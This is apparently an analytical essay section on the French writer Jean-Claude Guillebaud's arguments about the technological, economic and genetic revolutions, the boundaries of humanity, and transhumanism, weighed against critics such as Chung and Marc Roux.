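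## What did his essays argue about technology and human nature?

*Le Principe d'humanité* ("The Principle of Humanity"), Guillebaud's 380-page essay on technoscience, won the Prix européen de l'essai Charles Veillon. The publisher's description, Seuil's *Principe d'Humanité (Le)* (2001), dates the book's release to 24 August 2001 and opens with the paradox that people constantly invoke humanity as a value while the foundations of the idea are giving way.

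*Definition of Man*, apparently a talk, makes the same case more briefly. It seems to date from between mid-2001 and early 2002, because Guillebaud mentions the biologist Francisco Varela's death as recent and the French presidential election as upcoming.

### Three revolutions at once

Guillebaud thought that three revolutions were happening together. The economic one followed the collapse of communism and moved decisions from parliaments to markets, which he called "democratic dispossession". The digital one was changing ideas as basic as space and time, and creating a new "continent" that nobody had yet learnt to civilise. The genetic one gave people the power to alter their own species, which unsettled their understanding of reproduction and descent.

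He believed that people more or less knew how to criticise each revolution separately, but not how to think about them as one system. For example, he said, an ethics committee might examine a question in genetics seriously, but the market would then settle it on grounds of profit. Geneticists were also going into business with their own discoveries, so profit influenced what they chose to study as well as how others used the results. While French legislators were still debating the rules on donation, anyone could order sperm online from a Californian company, with a photograph of the donor and a price that depended on his IQ. That purchase involved all three revolutions, and no national law on bioethics could easily stop it.

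According to Richardson's (2002) review in the journal Foresight, *le principle d'humanité (the humanity principle)*, Guillebaud considered three answers to globalisation: a return to national sovereignty, stronger regional blocs such as the European Union, and leaving the markets to regulate the world. He expected none of them to work alone and put what hope he had in a combination.

He also predicted that if a market for human cloning appeared, somebody would clone humans whatever the committees recommended. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human being. France made reproductive cloning a crime in 2004, and many other countries have banned it. Parliaments passed those bans, which is the kind of political decision Guillebaud wanted, so the outcome counts against his fatalism about the market more than against his political remedy.

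### Five boundaries and the Nuremberg Code

Guillebaud went back to the Nuremberg Code to explain what was under threat. American judges wrote it in 1947, in their judgement on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its ten rules for experiments on human beings start with the subject's voluntary consent. Guillebaud considered the code the latest official and solemn definition of humanity, based on what the Nazis had violated.

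Guillebaud found its legal language austere and explained it through Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi described how the guards tattooed prisoners like cattle, left them without spoons so that they had to lap their soup like dogs, and took gold, hair and ash from the corpses as raw material. Guillebaud derived five boundaries around the human being from this account and called them front lines.

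Guillebaud argued that a boundary still separates humans from animals. He accepted that science had made the old distinctions obsolete, since great apes can learn up to three hundred signs, birds and insects use tools, and groups of chimpanzees pass on local habits. His main opponent on this question was the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the Great Ape Project, a campaign for basic rights for chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans.

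Guillebaud also thought that cognitive science was erasing the boundary between humans and machines by treating the brain as a computer. He asked how anyone who saw the brain this way could explain why killing a man is worse than switching off a computer.

Guillebaud argued that the trade in organs and patents on genes threatened the boundary between humans and things. He said that Europe had agreed in 1998 to patents on the human genome that even the Americans had not accepted, but the United States had been granting patents on human genes for years. His complaint about French politics was fairer, since Parliament had postponed its revision of the 1994 bioethics laws until after the 2002 presidential election. He said the country would discuss Prime Minister Lionel Jospin's Trotskyist past but not whether human beings could become things.

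He discussed the last two boundaries only briefly. He argued that a human being is more than a collection of organs, and he thought neuroscientists forgot this when they attacked psychoanalysis. He also argued that a human being is a subject, someone who can say "I". He accused the biologist Richard Dawkins of reducing that subject to a vehicle for genes, and Varela, who was drawn to Buddhism, of dissolving it. He asked who has human rights if there is no subject.

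The Nuremberg Code supports much less of this than Guillebaud suggested. It regulates experiments and does not define a human being. It does assume a line between humans and animals, because it requires researchers to test on animals first, and its rule of consent treats a person as more than material. But the Code doesn't mention machines, and neither does the passage from Levi, although Guillebaud also credits Levi with a boundary between humans and machines. Levi's testimony shows that the Nazis degraded people to animals and objects as part of exterminating them, but it does not show that primatologists or brain scientists have begun to do the same.

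### Chung's objections

The philosopher Chung objected that Guillebaud never systematically defines the principle of humanity, so she reconstructed it as an inalienable and ultimately sacred dignity with Kantian and Judeo-Christian roots. The five boundaries support her objection, since they list what a human being is not. Richardson, reviewing the book in the same year, took the principle to be close to the golden rule. The lack of a definition matters most for human embryos, which Guillebaud did not want researchers to use as instruments. An embryo is obviously not a machine, but people disagree about whether it already has a person's dignity, and the boundaries cannot settle that.

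Chung also thought that Guillebaud had missed Singer's point. Singer compares great apes with newborn babies and mentally handicapped people to show that reason cannot be what gives a being moral claims, because then these humans would have none. He bases moral claims instead on the capacity to suffer, which many animals have. In the talk, Guillebaud took the comparison to mean that the moral boundary should run between normal and handicapped people, which is nearly the opposite of Singer's argument. He also called Singer an advocate of deep ecology, a movement that Singer has criticised.

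But Guillebaud had some reason for alarm. Singer has argued that parents and doctors may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn, which no believer in inalienable dignity could accept. However, one can use Singer's criterion to answer Guillebaud's question about the computer. Killing a man is worse because the man can suffer and the computer, as far as anyone knew in 2001, could not.

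Chung accused him of a slippery slope and a false dilemma because he claimed that genetic screening leads inevitably to eugenics. She wanted him to separate therapy, which removes a grave defect for the good of the person who would have it, from enhancement, which improves future generations by arbitrary criteria. In the talk he said that genetics "does, of course, make significant promises" and was not the problem in itself, but he did not distinguish between the two uses. Chung's distinction would have made his case clearer but would not have settled it, because screening embryos usually means choosing one and discarding another, which cures nobody and fits neither of her categories well.

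Her last main objection was that he treats religion as the only alternative to science. The book ends by praising monotheism and calling for a new alliance between science and faith. She pointed out that philosophy could do justice to both without being atheist, and that he discusses hardly any philosophers of ethics apart from Singer, Gilbert Hottois and H. Tristram Engelhardt. Her objection is fair to the book's conclusion but less fair to his argument as a whole, which did not need the religious ending. In the talk he relied on a survivor's memoir, a court judgement and the jurist and psychoanalyst Pierre Legendre, and he wanted to return the questions to democratic politics, without mentioning the churches.

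Chung found fallacies throughout the book and suggested that philosophy teachers could use it for examples in a class on bad arguments. One of the fallacies was Guillebaud's claim that all cognitive scientists deny consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something). This is false, because intentional states are central to the work of some cognitive scientists, such as Jerry Fodor.

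Yet she thought he was right to connect the three revolutions and to treat bioethics as a political matter, and she cited gene patents and the marketing of genetically modified crops in poor countries as clear cases of a dangerous alliance between science and power. His attack on sociobiology, which explains morality by natural selection, also had some merit in her view. She recommended the book to general readers as a catalogue of the issues, provided they did not trust its account of his opponents, and she partly blamed philosophers for leaving the public debate to others.

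### *La Vie vivante*

Ten years later Guillebaud returned to the subject in *La Vie vivante* ("Living Life"), published by Les Arènes with the subtitle "Against the new prudes". In extracts that La Vie printed on 3 March 2011, Guillebaud (2011) introduced the book's main characters, the techno-prophets, who are researchers and entrepreneurs announcing a radically new kind of human being. He said the word was not just ironic, since many of them were brilliant people with coherent ideas. They shared a belief that technology could cure the world's ills better than politics or education. They expected genetically modified crops to end hunger, cameras to end street crime, and artificial wombs to free women.

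Guillebaud thought two ideas held the transhumanist programme together. The first was the convergence of technologies. He relied here on *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 400-page American report of June 2002, whose researchers expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science to merge and to extend human abilities and lifespan. He said that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce had sponsored the report and that some fifty researchers had worked on it. The second idea was the singularity, a point after which technology changes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Its best-known advocate was the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

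Guillebaud argued that this optimistic programme would bring back domination, which he called a "mutant category" in the title of the book's introduction. In his view, people who expect technology to solve social problems lose interest in politics and social rights, and so leave power to those who own the technology. He also argued that only a lucky minority would have access to enhancement for a long time.

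His most striking evidence was a 1993 interview in which the critic Mark Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec about this inequality. Moravec replied that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and that superintelligent robots would regard humanity as a failed experiment. This chilling answer shows Moravec's indifference to inequality, but it doesn't show a plan to create a ruling class, because he was predicting that machines would replace everyone, enhanced or not.

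The new prudes of the subtitle are largely the same people. In Guillebaud's view they despise the body as an obsolete container and want to be rid of it, whereas traditional prudes were ashamed of it. Critics had nicknamed Guillebaud "abbé" after his book on sex, and now he was calling others prudes. He also criticized religion. The last chapter of the Brazilian edition, *A Vida Viva* (2015), has headings on religious prudishness, an Islam that has repudiated its sensuality and a Christianity that has forgotten itself.

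### A misattributed creed

Guillebaud quoted a "profession of faith" that he said came from Kurzweil's latest book as proof that Kurzweil rejected every limit. Its speakers want to adopt human clones, devour transgenic feasts, make love in space, and live for twenty years or two centuries.

Somebody else almost certainly wrote these words. They match, nearly phrase for phrase, the *Manifeste des Mutants*, a French text by Les Mutants that was online by 2003. Guillebaud's version only leaves out a few items, such as terraforming Mars. According to Roux's *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (2017), Les Mutants were about ten people who wrote anonymously for a website between 2002 and 2008.

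The mistake may have come from a footnote. In *Qui sont les transhumanistes ?* (March 2008), Dubarry and Hornung quoted the same passage in a note to a sentence about Kurzweil. They named the manifesto as its source, but a hasty reader could have missed that. Chung had warned about this kind of error when she criticised Guillebaud's reliance on secondary sources.

The error matters because it presents a provocation by a tiny French group as the creed of the movement's most influential figure. The label "new prudes" also fits the passage badly. The group wanted to see infrared, hear ultrasound and smell pheromones, which suggests they wanted more from their bodies rather than to escape them.

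### "Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?"

Guillebaud (2017) set out his case against transhumanism in *Techno-prophètes ou savants fous ?*, written for the Quebec review Relations in the autumn of 2017. He reused some passages from 2011 almost word for word, but left out the false quotation. Instead he cited a declaration that 24 members of the World Transhumanist Association signed in 2002, foreseeing rejuvenation, greater intelligence and the end of suffering.

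He also returned to the American report, this time to show its links with business and politics. One of its contributors was Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, who had joined a nanotechnology lobby the year before. Guillebaud wrote that the report contained no social or ethical considerations except a vague allusion to human welfare and dignity. This is an exaggeration, because the report's summary makes the promised benefits depend on proper attention to ethical issues and the needs of society. He could fairly have objected that the report gave these questions little space compared with the promised benefits.

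Guillebaud wrote that if some people are enhanced, those who are not will become "sub-men" by contrast. He recalled that Hitler had divided humanity in this way, and repeated Legendre's warning that a "post-Hitlerian" society might result. But this does not follow automatically if, as Guillebaud believed, every human being has the same inalienable dignity, because stronger or cleverer people would have no more of it than others. The danger is that the enhanced would refuse to recognise this equality and would have the power to act accordingly.

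He saw immortality as the final goal of the techno-prophets. He held that mortality defines the human condition rather than being a flaw in it, because humans die and, unlike animals, know that they will. He drew on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that birth is life's answer to death, so abolishing death would mean abolishing birth as well. The world would then fill with old people who already knew one another, and would lose "the surprise of those who have never existed".

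Marc Roux, of the French transhumanist association Technoprog, had answered both points in a talk in January 2017, eight months before the article appeared. He accepted that enhancement could split humanity into groups advancing at different speeds. But he argued that the powerful have always been the first to benefit from new technology, so the problem is political and not specific to transhumanism. He also hoped that biotechnology would reduce the inequalities people are born with. He dismissed immortality as a religious idea, arguing that a mind that depends on finite matter can never be certain of lasting for ever. He said "the death of death" was only a slogan for attracting the media. His association wanted people to live longer in good health.

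This is a good reply to the claim that transhumanists want to abolish death, but it does not answer a weaker form of Jonas's argument. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average length of life. A country of 80 million people who live for 80 years has a million births a year. If they lived for 800 years, it would have only 100,000. Roux did not discuss the possibility that newcomers would become rare without disappearing.

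Roux also disputed the portrayal of transhumanists as people without a conscience. In surveys of the international association's roughly 2,000 members, more than 40% called themselves technoprogressives, who focus on social and environmental questions, and about 20% were libertarians. But he conceded that the big Californian companies, Guillebaud's main target, were the ones building "real" transhumanism. Roux's moderates had little influence over them.

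In the last step of his argument, Guillebaud argued that Christians had been the first to resist because they believe in a single humanity, equal before God. He quoted St Paul that there is neither Jew nor Greek, slave nor free, and recalled the Valladolid debate of 1550–1551, in which the Dominican Bartolomé de Las Casas defended the peoples of the Americas against Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who relied on Aristotle. Sepúlveda was a Christian theologian too, so the example counts both for and against his argument. Guillebaud added that Christians cannot treat the body as a burden, because they believe God took on a human body. The Christian tradition is less united than he made it sound in 2017. He had himself pointed out in 2011 that the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin favoured improving humanity, possibly into a "superior human species".

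### Artificial intelligence

Guillebaud wrote little about artificial intelligence as a subject in itself. In 2001 or 2002 he attacked the idea that the brain is a computer. In 2011 he opened his chapter on hatred of the body with a section on strong and weak artificial intelligence, terms the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. Weak artificial intelligence uses programs as tools for studying the mind, while strong artificial intelligence is the claim that the right program would have a mind. The next heading in the chapter is "The human being on a diskette". The order suggests that he connected the two ideas because, if a mind is a program, someone could in principle copy it and leave the body behind.

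Guillebaud wrote in the 2017 article that anyone who believes the brain is nothing but a set of neural circuits can imagine downloading a person's thoughts and memories onto a hard disk, and suppose that they are the whole person. He called the idea madness. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, he traced it to the founders of cybernetics, who met ten times between 1946 and 1953 to work out a purely physical science of the mind.

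But a person can reject copying without rejecting that science. Roux, a materialist, also doubted that a copied mind would continue the original person's life, because the copy might well be somebody else. Guillebaud assumed that the two ideas were either both right or both wrong, so he attacked a whole theory of the mind when he could have made a simpler objection.

Any column he wrote on artificial intelligence between 2017 and 2025 is hard to find, though La Vie or Sud Ouest may have printed one. It is therefore unclear what he thought of the chatbots that came into everyday use in the last three years of his life.
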